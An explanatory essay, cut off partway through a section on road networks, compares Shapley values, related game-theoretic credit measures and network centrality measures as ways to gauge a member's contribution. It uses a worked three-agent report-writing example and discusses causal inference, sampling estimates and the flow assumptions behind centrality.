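# Shapley values and network centrality as measures of an agent's contribution to a collective, and what they can say about causes

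## What are we asking when we ask how much one member contributed?

When people, programs, neurons or firms produce a result together, researchers have two common families of measures of each member's contribution. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages what a member adds to every possible group of the others. It comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups of players can achieve and how they might divide the proceeds. Centrality measures, which come from research on social networks, score each member's position in a network, a map of who has links to whom.

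The simplest use of the Shapley value is to divide money, such as a joint profit or a shared bill. It also measures voting power. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, gives the example of a 100-seat parliament where 51 votes pass a law. A party's power depends on how often its votes turn a losing group of parties into a winning one, and this can differ greatly from its share of the seats. In brain research, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, switched off combinations of units in an artificial neural network to find out what each unit contributed to the output. Psychologists compute centrality for the symptoms of depression, and neuroscientists compute it for regions of the brain, often to help choose targets for treatment.

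Engineers who build teams of AI agents are more recent users. Each agent is a program that runs on a large language model and has its own role, such as planner or checker, and the agents usually pass messages to one another. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, scored the agents in such teams to find the bottlenecks. Other researchers use the scores as rewards during training. Under the method in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), each agent receives part of the team's score as its reward, and an agent that lowers the team's performance receives a negative reward. The method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) is also named after Shapley, but in practice it bases a worker's reward on a single comparison between the team's accuracy with that worker's part and without it.

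### A team of three

Some joint work is easy to divide into individual contributions. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count the bricks each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to measure their shares by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick.

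Game theorists avoid this problem by asking what each possible group would have achieved without the rest, rather than who did which part of the work. An agent, or member, is any unit whose contribution someone wants to measure. A coalition is any subset of the agents, from the empty set to the full team. The value function, also known as the characteristic function, assigns to every coalition S a number v(S), called the coalition's worth, which is the result S would achieve.

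Suppose a team that writes reports has two writers, A and B, and a reviewer, C. Either writer can produce the same draft, which scores 60 out of 100 for quality. C can raise a draft's score by 30 points but produces nothing alone.

| Coalition S | Worth v(S) | What the coalition produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nobody | 0 | nothing |
| A | 60 | a draft |
| B | 60 | the same draft |
| C | 0 | nothing, for lack of a draft to review |
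| A, B | 60 | the same draft twice, no better than once |
| A, C | 90 | a reviewed draft |
| B, C | 90 | a reviewed draft |
| A, B, C | 90 | a reviewed draft and a spare |

A member's marginal contribution to a coalition is the coalition's worth with that member minus its worth without. It depends heavily on who is already in the coalition. A adds 60 points when no one else is there, nothing when B is already there, and 90 when C is. Of those 90 points, 60 come from the draft and 30 from improving it, which takes both a writer and a reviewer.

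A table like this is hard to obtain. A team of n agents has 2ⁿ coalitions, which means eight for three agents and 1,024 for ten, and ordinarily only the full team ever works. The other rows describe what would happen if only some of the agents took part, so someone has to run the smaller teams or guess their scores. Lu and colleagues ran every coalition, and kept their teams to between four and six agents to make this feasible. They measured a coalition's worth by its average score over many tasks, since a language model may do well on one run and badly on the next. They also had to decide how a team should carry on when one of its agents is missing.

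The table also assumes that agents outside a coalition cannot reduce what the coalition achieves, which Serrano makes explicit for the basic model. If B left and set up a rival service that drew away C's attention, the value of 90 for A and C would depend on B's actions too.

An agent has no single contribution, because its contribution also depends on which result someone chooses to put in the table. Lu and colleagues examined a team of agents for medical diagnosis and found that an agent's contribution to accurate diagnoses was often only weakly related to its contribution to ethical conduct, and that some agents helped one and harmed the other.

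Centrality measures need a different kind of information. A network consists of nodes, which here are the agents, and edges, the links between pairs of nodes. In the report-writing team the writers send their drafts to C and C sends comments back, while A and B never write to each other:

A — C — B

Edges can have a direction, if messages flow only one way, and a weight, if some links carry more than others. What an edge represents varies a good deal between fields. In the teams that Lu and colleagues studied, an edge is a channel that the designers opened between two programs. *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference* (Dablander and Hinne, 2019) discusses networks in which an edge is a statistical finding. Two symptoms share an edge if they are still associated after the researcher controls for all the other symptoms, even if nobody has seen anything pass from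 one to the other.

Neither the table nor the network determines the other. The messages would still run A–C–B if A wrote the first half of each report and B the second, but then losing either writer would ruin the report. If A and B also chatted with each other, the network would gain a link, but the table would stay the same as long as the chat didn't improve the drafts.

### Four questions behind one word

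A client who has received a report worth 90 points asks how much A contributed to it. She could mean at least four things:

- How should A, B and C divide the fee?
- What would happen to the score if someone dropped A from the team, or gave A better tools?
- In the team's past reports, did high scores go together with a lot of work from A?
- Was it A who brought about the 90 on this particular report?

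The question about the fee is about fairness. Serrano presents the Shapley value as a good normative answer based on principles of fair division, under which those who add more to the groups they belong to should earn more. Two people who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about these principles, and no further experiment will settle their disagreement.

We can find out what happens without A by running the team without A and looking at the score. The essay *Shapley values* (2019) gives a formula for impact that makes the same kind of comparison, subtracting the value of the world without an agent from the value of the world with that agent. It argues that this difference gives odd results when several parties contribute to an outcome, and that Shapley values do better. That may well be right as a criticism of how to assign credit. But a donor who wants to know what will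 happen if she withdraws her money is asking about the difference itself, even if the differences for several donors add up oddly.

Lewontin criticized a similar confusion about heritability, which is the share of the variation in a trait, within some population, that is associated with genetic differences. A simple change in the environment can transform a trait even if its heritability is 1.0, the maximum. Heritability is therefore no guide to how much a treatment or a better environment could do, though people had used it as one. Lewontin notes that inborn errors of metabolism are curable, which would be impossible if a heritability of 1.0 ruled out such changes.

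A lawsuit makes it easier to tell apart the questions about past reports and about this particular report. More than three thousand women sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, Dawid and Musio (2021) take one of the test cases, a woman they call Juanita, and vary what is known about her. If she has just started on the drug, is she likely to develop diabetes? If she has diabetes, did she take the drug? Answering either question takes good records of similar patients and some probability theory, and neither is really about causes. If she is still deciding whether to take the drug, should she? To answer that, she has to compare what would happen if she took it with what would happen if she didn't, which is the same sort of comparison as running the team with A and without A.

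Finally, suppose that she took Lipitor for three years and developed diabetes. Was it because of the drug? Dawid and Musio point out that this is a strange question, because we already know that she took the drug and that she is ill. Only the relation between the two facts is uncertain. The court also treated this as a separate question. The women had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had done so in their own cases. The court left the general claim open for the highest dose, 80 milligrams, but still ruled for Pfizer because the women in the test cases could not show that the drug had caused their own diabetes.

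Philosophers call an event that helped bring about one particular outcome an actual cause. The report-writing example shows why such causes are troublesome. Suppose A and B both turned in drafts and C happened to pick up A's. The client is reading A's words, but without A the score would still have been 90, because C would have reviewed B's draft.

People who work with these measures move between the questions without much warning. Fakhar and colleagues introduce the Shapley value as a member's fair share of the outcome and, a few sentences later, describe it as the member's causal contribution. People can make the same shift with centrality. Dablander and Hinne treat a node as important to the degree that manipulating it changes how the network works. That is a claim about the effects of an intervention, and they warn that a network of statistical associations does not support it without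 further assumptions or experiments.

### Observing and intervening

Past records are usually all that anyone has, but what they show can differ from what would happen if someone acted. CUNY's *Causation and Lurking Variables (1 of 2)*, a page from an introductory statistics course, gives the example of a city where fires attended by more firefighters do more damage. Serious fires bring out more firefighters and also destroy more property, so the pattern doesn't show that firefighters cause damage. The seriousness of the fire is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things go together even if neither affects the other.

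Statisticians mark the difference in their notation. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happened to equal x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone sets X to x. Heavy damage is likely among fires that fifty firefighters attended, but sending fifty firefighters to the next fire, whatever its size, would presumably make heavy damage less likely.

Setting a value in this sense is an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines an intervention on a variable as overriding whatever normally determines it while leaving all other causal processes alone. A randomised trial is the standard way to attempt this. Education and health insurance ordinarily influence who takes a drug, but they don't when a coin toss decides who takes it.

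A confounder can hide a real contribution as well as create the appearance of one. Suppose that half of the report-writing team's jobs are easy and half are hard. On an easy job, a draft scores 80 points without review and 100 with it. On a hard job, it scores 40 without review and 80 with it. The averages are 60 and 90, as in the table. Now suppose the manager assigns C only to the hard jobs, where review adds the most points. Reviewed and unreviewed reports will then both score 80 in the records, and a reader will conclude that C makes no difference.

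Dawid and Musio accept that records can sometimes support causal conclusions, such as when the analyst knows how people chose who got which treatment and has data on everything that guided the choice. Otherwise the analyst has to make usually untestable assumptions about how the undisturbed system relates to the same system under intervention. In the manager's case, even full knowledge of how the manager chose would not be enough, because every hard job got a review and no easy job did. The analyst could not compare reviewed and unreviewed jobs of the same difficulty. If the manager had instead tossed a coin to decide whether each job got a review, the reviewed reports would have averaged about 90 and the others about 60.

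## How does the Shapley value divide a joint result?

Shapley's method has the members join the team one at a time, in random order, and credits each with what it adds to the group already there. A member's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible joining orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described this value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random.

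A team of n members can assemble in n! orders, where n! stands for n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Let P be the set of members who come before member i in a given order, and P ∪ {i} the same set with i added. Then i's Shapley value, φᵢ, is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

where the sum runs over all n! orders. The report-writing team has only six:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
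| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Average | 35 | 35 | 20 |

The credits in each row take the team from nothing to the full result, so they add up to 90, and so do the averages. Whichever writer arrives first gets all the credit for the draft. C earns 30 points for the review if a writer is already there, which happens in four of the six orders. When C arrives first, those 30 points go to the next writer.

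Some of these orders repeat the same comparison. In both A, B, C and B, A, C, for example, C joins a team of two writers. Grouping the repeats gives a formula over coalitions:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Those members can be ordered in |S|! ways, and the members after i can be ordered in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. In a team of three, the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining each single colleague and 1/3 for joining both. A's value is therefore 60/3 + 0/6 + 90/6 + 0/3 = 35, as before.

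Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, also write the formula in a form that makes the weights easier to understand. Every size of coalition, from 0 to n − 1, gets the same total weight, and coalitions of the same size share it equally. In a team of ten, what a member adds alone has a weight of 1/10, while what they add to any one of the 126 possible groups of four others has a weight of 1/1,260. In one of Shapley's examples, a landlord owns a cornfield that n − 1 peasants can work. The landlord is equally likely to arrive at any point in the order, so his value is the average of the harvests that each number of peasants from 0 to n − 1 would bring in.

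### Leave-one-out, Banzhaf and Owen values

The leave-one-out score compares only the full team with the team missing one member. Without A, the report still scores 90, so A's score is 0, and so is B's. Without C, it scores 60, so C's score is 30. C therefore ranks first by leave-one-out score but last by Shapley value. Both calculations are correct. In the full team, either writer can be replaced by the other, but nobody can replace the reviewer. The Shapley value also counts the smaller teams in which a writer is indispensable.

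The leave-one-out scores add up to 30, although the team produced 90. In other cases, they add up to more than the total produced. *Shapley values* describes two donors who each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit. Each donor's leave-one-out score is 15, for a total of 30, while each donor's Shapley value is 7.5. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, notes that economists have long used the principle of paying people their marginal contributions, but that the payments generally don't match the amount available.

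The Banzhaf value, a common measure of voting power, averages what a member adds to each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions they could join, with equal weight on each coalition. This is the member's expected contribution if a fair coin toss decides whether each colleague is present. A's Banzhaf value is (60 + 0 + 90 + 0)/4 = 37.5.

| Score | A | B | C | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | 35 | 35 | 20 | 90 |
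| Leave-one-out score | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Banzhaf value | 37.5 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 97.5 |

In larger teams, coin tosses rarely produce a very small or very large group. For a member of a team of ten, the Banzhaf value puts 49 per cent of the weight on groups of four or five colleagues, while the Shapley value puts 20 per cent on them.

The Banzhaf values don't add up to 90, but they have a different advantage, which Han (2021), in *Game-theoretic Payoff Allocation in Multiagent Machine Learning Systems*, calls 2-efficiency. If two members merge into one, the merged member's value equals the sum of their separate values. For example, if A and B register as a single writer, their joint Banzhaf value is 75, the same as their separate values combined. Their joint Shapley value is also 75, but their separate Shapley values add up to only 70, so merging gains them 5 points at C's expense.

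A member can also gain by splitting itself into copies. Han found that this can increase the member's total Shapley value, but not its total Banzhaf value, in teams where a member adds less the more colleagues are already present. If A and B were the whole team and either could produce the same 60-point draft, each would have a Shapley value of 30. If A entered a copy of itself, each of the three members would get 20 points, giving A a total of 40. This matters when the members are programs or datasets, which are easy to copy.

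In 1977, Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley value to teams with subgroups, such as departments. The Owen value averages only over orders in which the members of each subgroup arrive together. If A and B form a writing department, C can no longer arrive between them, which leaves four orders. A and B then get 37.5 each and C gets 15. If A and C form a department instead, A gets 37.5, B gets 30 and C gets 22.5. The method is equivalent to dividing the result among the departments by Shapley value and then dividing each department's share among its members, taking into account what they could achieve with the other departments. The Myerson value, from the same year, adapts the Shapley value to a network by letting only connected members cooperate.

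### Why the axioms allow only one answer

Since other weights are possible, a case for Shapley's has to come from somewhere. It usually comes from four axioms, or requirements on any method of division:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the full team's result.
- Symmetry: two members who add the same amount to every coalition of the others get equal shares.
- Null player: a member who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
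- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each member's share under it is the sum of that member's shares under the two.

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value*, Shapley originally listed three axioms, the first of which covered both efficiency and null players. Only one method of division satisfies all three.

The standard proof, which Airiau, in *Cooperative Games Lecture 7*, presents, breaks a value function into simple pieces called unanimity games. Each piece belongs to some group T and is worth a fixed amount to any coalition that contains all of T, and nothing to any other coalition. The axioms leave no choice about how to divide such a piece. Members outside T never add anything, so they get nothing. Members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and those shares have to add up to the fixed amount. Every value function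 is a sum of such pieces in exactly one way, and additivity says to add up the shares. For the report-writing team the pieces are:

| Group T | Amount | What it represents | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | A's draft | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 60 | B's draft | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| A, B | −60 | the second draft is redundant | −30 | −30 | 0 |
| A, C | 30 | review of A's draft | 15 | 0 | 15 |
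| B, C | 30 | review of B's draft | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| A, B, C | −30 | the second review is redundant | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Sum | 90 | | 35 | 35 | 20 |

The game theorist H. P. Young replaced the null-player and additivity axioms with strong monotonicity in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982), a working paper that led to a result he published in 1985. Under strong monotonicity, if the team changes so that a member's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, that member's share must not fall. The Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric method that meets this condition. Hart points out that it is enough to require that a member's share depend only on that member's own marginal contributions, which is a weaker condition.

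The table of pieces also shows roughly how Young's proof works. The first three rows don't affect what C adds to any coalition, so C's share must be the same without them. Removing such rows gives simpler games whose shares are already known. Members who appear in every remaining row are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency determine their shares. Additivity therefore follows from the other requirements.

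Hart also describes a method he developed with Andreu Mas-Colell that needs just one condition. They assign each team a number called its potential, so that the drops in potential from removing each member in turn add up to the team's actual result. Only one potential meets this condition, apart from an arbitrary added constant, and each member's drop is their Shapley value. In the example, the full team has a potential of 110, a writer and reviewer have 75, and the two writers have 90. A's share is therefore 110 − 75 = 35, and C's is 110 − 90 = 20.

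### Fairness or fact?

Uniqueness is only as persuasive as the axioms behind it, and none of them is a discovery about how teams work.

Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole result, just as the client's whole fee should go to somebody. The effects of removing people need not add up this way. Removing only A or only B loses no points, but removing both loses all 90.

Symmetry is a fairness requirement. An experiment can show that A and B are interchangeable in the table, but not that interchangeable members deserve equal pay. Someone might object that A worked on the draft for a week and B for an hour. Without symmetry, we could pay everyone according to the single order A, B, C, which gives them 60, 0 and 30 and satisfies the other three axioms. *Shapley values* says additivity makes the order of arrival irrelevant, but this example suggests that symmetry does.

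The null-player axiom, which assigns zero to a member who never changes the result of any coalition, comes closest to a claim about the world, since it is natural to say that such a member has no effect on the result. Even so, paying that member nothing is a choice, and a team that divides its income equally chooses differently. The converse of the axiom doesn't hold, because a member who helps some coalitions and harms others can have a Shapley value of zero and still have a large effect on their results.

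Additivity requires the credit an agent gets on separate tasks to add up to its credit for the tasks combined. In the earlier example, a draft scores 80 on easy jobs and 40 on hard ones, and review raises these scores to 100 and 80. C's Shapley value is 13⅓ on an easy job and 26⅔ on a hard one. If half the jobs are of each kind, the average is 20, the same as C's value in the table of average scores. This is convenient for measuring a team over many tasks. But the axiom can't establish whether the results really do add up, which depends on the world or the client's preferences. In the original table, every draft scores 60 and every reviewed draft 90. If the client pays only for reports that score at least 75, a coalition succeeds exactly when it has the reviewer and at least one writer. C then gets two thirds of the credit and each writer gets one sixth, so C moves from last place to first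 though nobody has changed how they work. Shapley found the same numbers for a market with two right-hand gloves and one left-hand glove, where only a pair is worth anything.

### Estimating the value from a sample

Both formulas require the worth of every coalition. A team of twenty has 1,048,576 coalitions, and a team of thirty has over a billion. Some teams have enough structure to allow a shortcut, as with the landlord and his interchangeable peasants. In general, though, computing Shapley values is #P-hard, as *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019) notes. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logical puzzle, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

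The usual workaround is to average over a random sample of orders. Mann and Shapley used such sampling in 1960 to study voting in the US electoral college, according to *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021). Each order gives a marginal contribution for all n members and requires only n + 1 coalition worths, because the worth after one member joins is also the worth before the next one does.

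The typical error of an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of orders sampled, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. In the six orders above, A's marginal contributions have a standard deviation of about 36 points. If the contributions of a member of a larger team varied as much, an estimate from 100 random orders would typically be off by about 3.6 points, and one from 400 orders by about 1.8.

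Maleki and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds for a limited sample, because an earlier one held exactly only as the sample grew to infinity. If a member's marginal contributions lie within a range of width r, it is enough to sample

m ≥ r² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

orders to keep the error below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For a range of 90 points, an error of 5 points and a probability of 95 per cent, that comes to 598 orders. The number of members does not appear in the formula. In a team of twenty, 598 orders involve at most about 11,400 different coalitions, roughly one per cent of the total. The guarantee applies to each member separately, and covering all twenty at once takes somewhat more.

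One way to also get more out of each run is to follow every sampled order with its reverse. *Shapley Values: Paired-Sampling Approximations* (2025) proves that a single pair gives the exact values if no interaction involves more than two members. The report-writing team has a three-way interaction, the redundant second review, so one pair isn't enough. The order A, B, C and its reverse give estimates of 30, 45 and 15. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why pairing helps more generally. We can split any value function into a part that changes sign when a coalition swaps places with everyone outside it, and a part that stays the same. The Shapley value depends only on the part that changes sign, and pairing filters out the rest.

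Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, instead fit a simple statistical model to the sampled coalitions, calculate that model's Shapley values and use samples to correct for the model's errors. On eight datasets, the error in the estimates was up to 11 times lower than with the most popular method of sampling orders. The members in those tests were inputs to a predictive model, so the improvement in accuracy could be quite different for a team of agents.

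### Coalitions that never existed

Sampling reduces the number of worths needed, but it doesn't supply them. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to decide what to keep in a language model's context, predicts v(S) with a trained model. Its error bound has two parts. One comes from sampling and shrinks as the number of sampled orders grows. The other is twice the largest error in the predicted worths, and more sampling doesn't reduce it. Predictions that are off by up to 5 points can therefore put a Shapley value off by as much as 10.

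The worth of each coalition is easiest to calculate when the whole team is simulated. In *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks*, Fakhar, Hadaeghi and colleagues (2025) ran about 7 billion combinations of virtual lesions on a simulated human brain to measure how strongly each region influences every other. The simulation was a set of equations fitted to data from 70 healthy young people. The resulting values describe the model, and they apply to real brains only to the extent that the model would respond to damage as a brain does.

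Han faced the same problem in training simulated robots whose parts act as separate agents. The robot as a whole receives a reward, but a coalition of some of its parts does not. Training takes millions of steps, so rerunning the simulation for every coalition at each step was not feasible. Han instead had the system learn a model of its environment and use it to predict what those coalitions would have achieved. This also required deciding what an absent part does.

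Shapley defined v(S) as what the members of S can guarantee whatever the others do, and the client who received the 90-point report knows this for only the last row of the table. Many different tables would produce the same 35, 35 and 20, and others with the same last row would divide the credit differently. If C, who has never worked alone, could have written a 30-point report alone, and every other row is correct, the leave-one-out scores would still be 0, 0 and 30, but each member's Shapley value would be 30.

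## What do network centrality measures count?

You can calculate a centrality score from the network alone, without knowing what any coalition would achieve. A map of who talks to whom is usually much easier to get than the results of teams that never worked together. According to the GESIS Methods Hub, a website for social scientists, one online catalogue listed 403 centrality measures in April 2023.

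The idea of network centrality dates from 1948, when Alex Bavelas suggested that people's positions in a small group's communication network were related to their influence. Researchers proposed many competing definitions over the next thirty years, which Freeman (1979) tried to organize in *Centrality in Social Networks*. He started from a case that everyone agreed on, that the most central node in a star is its hub, which is linked to all the other nodes while they have no links to each other. The hub has the most links, lies on the largest number of shortest routes between other nodes, and is closest to everyone. In other networks, each of these three properties can belong to a different node.

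They come apart in this network of five colleagues:

```
P
| \
|  R — S — T
| /
Q
```

P, Q and R all talk to one another, R also talks to S, and S is T's only contact. R ranks first on every measure below. P and S have two contacts each, and which of them ranks higher depends on the measure.

### Seven measures

Degree centrality is the number of links a node has. Freeman treats it as an index of how active a person can be in the group's communication. P and S both score 2.

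Closeness centrality depends on distance, which is the number of links on the shortest path between two nodes. For node i in a network of n nodes, it is

closeness of i = (n − 1) / (sum of the distances from i to all other nodes)

S is one step from R and T and two steps from P and Q, a total of 6, so its closeness is 4/6, or 0.67. P's distances add up to 7, which gives 0.57. Freeman argues that closeness matters because a person who is close to everyone relies less on go-betweens, and because news that starts with that person reaches everyone sooner. If some node can't be reached, its distance is infinite and the formula no longer works.

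Betweenness centrality counts how often a node lies on the shortest paths between others:

betweenness of i = Σ (shortest paths from j to k through i) / (all shortest paths from j to k)

The sum runs over every pair of other nodes j and k. R lies between P and S, P and T, Q and S, and Q and T, so it scores 4. S lies between T and each of the other three nodes, so it scores 3. P, Q and T score 0. Freeman links betweenness to control because a go-between can hold back or distort a message.

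With eigenvector centrality, a contact counts for more if that contact is central too. Each node's score c is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores:

λcᵢ = Σ cⱼ, summed over i's neighbours j

Here λ is the largest number for which these equations have a solution where not everyone scores zero. In this network it is about 2.21. Only the ratios between scores matter, so we can set R's score to 1. P then gets about 0.82 and S about 0.57. Both know R, but P scores higher because P's other contact, Q, also knows R, while S's other contact, T, knows nobody else.

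Katz–Bonacich centrality counts walks, which are routes along the links that may visit the same node more than once. Let wᵢ(ℓ) be the number of walks of ℓ steps that start at i. The score is

cᵢ = δwᵢ(1) + δ²wᵢ(2) + δ³wᵢ(3) + …

where δ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes longer walks count for less. It has to be below 1/λ, which is about 0.45 here, or the sum is infinite.

PageRank was Google's method for ranking web pages. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) compares it to an idealised random surfer.

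 The surfer in *The PageRank Citation Ranking* clicks on links at random, and in the usual version sometimes jumps to a random page instead. A node's score is the share of time the surfer spends there:

cᵢ = (1 − α)/n + α Σ cⱼ/dⱼ, summed over i's neighbours j

Here α is the chance of following a link, usually 0.85, and dⱼ is the number of links j has. On the web, where links have a direction, the sum covers only the pages that link to i. This time S scores higher than P, 0.21 to 0.19. A surfer who follows a link from T can only go to S, whereas one who follows a link from Q can go to P or R.

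Diffusion centrality describes the spread of news. In the version that Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2014), in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, use, one person starts a piece of news, and people who hear it pass it on to each neighbour with probability q in the next period. After L periods it stops, perhaps because the news is stale or people are bored with it. The score is the expected number of times that anyone hears the news:

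cᵢ = qwᵢ(1) + q²wᵢ(2) + … + qᴸwᵢ(L)

This is the Katz–Bonacich sum cut off after L steps. If L is 1, it ranks people by degree. As L grows, it approaches Katz–Bonacich centrality if q is below 1/λ, and the eigenvector ranking if q is above 1/λ.

| Measure | P | Q | R | S | T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Degree | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Closeness | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Betweenness | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
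| Eigenvector (R = 1) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Katz–Bonacich (δ = 0.25) | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.61 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| PageRank (α = 0.85) | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Diffusion (q = 1, L = 2) | 7 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

In the last row, P scores higher than S even though P's news reaches fewer people. If everyone always passes the news on, then after two periods news from S has reached all four colleagues, while news from P has reached everyone but T. P scores higher because the formula counts how many times people hear the news, not how many people hear it. Q and R repeat P's news to each other and back to P, and every repeat adds to the score. That could be the right thing to count for an advertiser who thinks people need to hear a message several times, but not for someone announcing a fire drill, who needs to reach everyone.

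### One form for all of them

Bloch, Jackson and Tebaldi (2016), in *Centrality Measures in Networks*, show that the standard measures have more in common than their formulas suggest. Each starts from a list of numbers that describe a node's position, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results:

cᵢ = Σ (weight for ℓ) × sᵢ(ℓ)

Some measures need a limit of such sums, as eigenvector centrality does. The measures differ in which list they use:

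- Degree uses the number of nodes at distance 1. A common variant of closeness uses the number at every distance, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.
- Katz–Bonacich, eigenvector and diffusion centrality use the number of walks of each length.
- Betweenness uses the shortest paths between other nodes that pass through the node.

The lists explain why the measures rank P and S differently. P has two colleagues at distance 1, one at distance 2 and one at distance 3, while S has two at distance 1 and two at distance 2, so any weights that fall with distance put S ahead. But P has 2, 5 and 11 walks of one, two and three steps, against 2, 4 and 8 for S. P also has more walks at every greater length, so any discount that gives some weight to walks of more than one step puts P ahead.

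Bloch and colleagues derive the additive form from three axioms. Under monotonicity, higher numbers in the list can't lower a node's score. Under symmetry, the score depends only on those numbers, not on the node's name. Additivity, which they consider much the strongest, requires each part of the list to count separately, so a contact at distance 2 adds the same amount whether a person has one direct contact or fifty. Researchers had already been relying on this assumption without stating it.

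Two of these axioms share their names with Shapley's but serve a different purpose. Centrality has no counterpart to his efficiency axiom because there is no result to divide. The formulas contain links, distances, paths and walks, plus a constant or two that the analyst picks, but no outcomes. In the report-writing team, where both writers exchange messages only with the reviewer, C, C ranks first on all seven measures. That ranking would stay the same if C's comments started to ruin the drafts instead of improving them.

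### What travels along the links

Inferring a result from a node's position requires a further assumption about what happens on the network. The network researcher Stephen Borgatti argued in *Centrality and network flow* (2005) that the usual measures already contain such assumptions, whether or not their users notice. He classified flows by the route they take and by how they spread. Traffic may follow shortest paths, paths that never revisit a node, trails that never reuse a link, or unrestricted walks. An item may move from one node to the next, or copies of it may go to one neighbour at a time or to all neighbours at once.

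On Borgatti's view, a centrality score gives the expected number of times that traffic will reach a node, or how soon it will arrive, provided the traffic is of the type the measure assumes. Bringmann, Elmer and colleagues (2019), in *What do centrality measures measure in psychological networks?*, illustrate his types of traffic with everyday examples. A parcel moves from place to place by an efficient route, which suits betweenness and closeness. Warnings about a computer virus go from each person to all their email contacts at once, which suits degree and closeness. HIV passes to one person at a time and stays with those who already have it, which does not suit betweenness, closeness or degree.

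A centrality measure can be far off when its assumptions don't match how things move through the network. Suppose a banknote circulates among the five colleagues, and whoever has it hands it to a randomly chosen contact. In the long run it will spend a fifth of the time with P and a fifth with S. Degree correctly gives them equal scores. Betweenness gives P a score of 0 and S a score of 3, because it is based on shortest paths to a destination, and the banknote has no destination.

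Borgatti concluded from simulations that the standard formulas are fully applicable only to the flows they were designed for, which do not include most of the flows that researchers usually care about. Bockholt and Zweig (2021), in *A systematic evaluation of assumptions in centrality measures by empirical flow data*, tested whether the error is small in practice. They used records of air travel in the United States, public transport journeys in London, and two games in which players find their way through Wikipedia links or from one English word to another. They replaced the assumptions in betweenness and closeness, such as shortest paths and equal traffic between every pair of nodes, with what the travellers and players had actually done.

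The overall betweenness rankings stayed similar, but individual nodes moved a great deal, including some near the top. In the word game, where players change one letter at a time, "ART" rose from 111th place to 2nd when Bockholt and Zweig counted the players' real routes. The closeness rankings were less robust.

Anchorage has a high betweenness among American airports because nearly every shortest route between Alaska and the contiguous states passes through it. Few passengers make those trips, so its score drops when real traffic is counted. Holborn station in London scores higher when real traffic is counted. A passenger from King's Cross to South Kensington will usually stay on the Piccadilly line for 13 minutes, passing through Holborn. The network map shows a 9-minute route that starts on the Victoria line, but only because it leaves out the time it takes to change trains. Five Wikipedia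 players had to get from "Train" to "Apple", which takes at least three clicks. None of them found a shortest route, and all five went through "Food", which isn't on any of the shortest routes.

A high correlation between whole rankings is therefore only partly reassuring, because people often calculate centrality to choose one airport to expand or one person to approach, and individual positions in the rankings changed most.

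### A bridge and a shortcut

Even an exact count of the traffic through a link is not enough to predict what happens if the link closes, because the traffic may have another route. Transport researchers often use betweenness to find the links whose loss would do the most damage. Bhagat-Conway (2026), in *Betweenness Centrality is not a Network Resilience Metric*, constructed three imaginary road networks to show why this is a mistake. Each has 168 nodes, and the betweenness scores are for roads rather than junctions, so a road's score is the number of shortest paths that use it.

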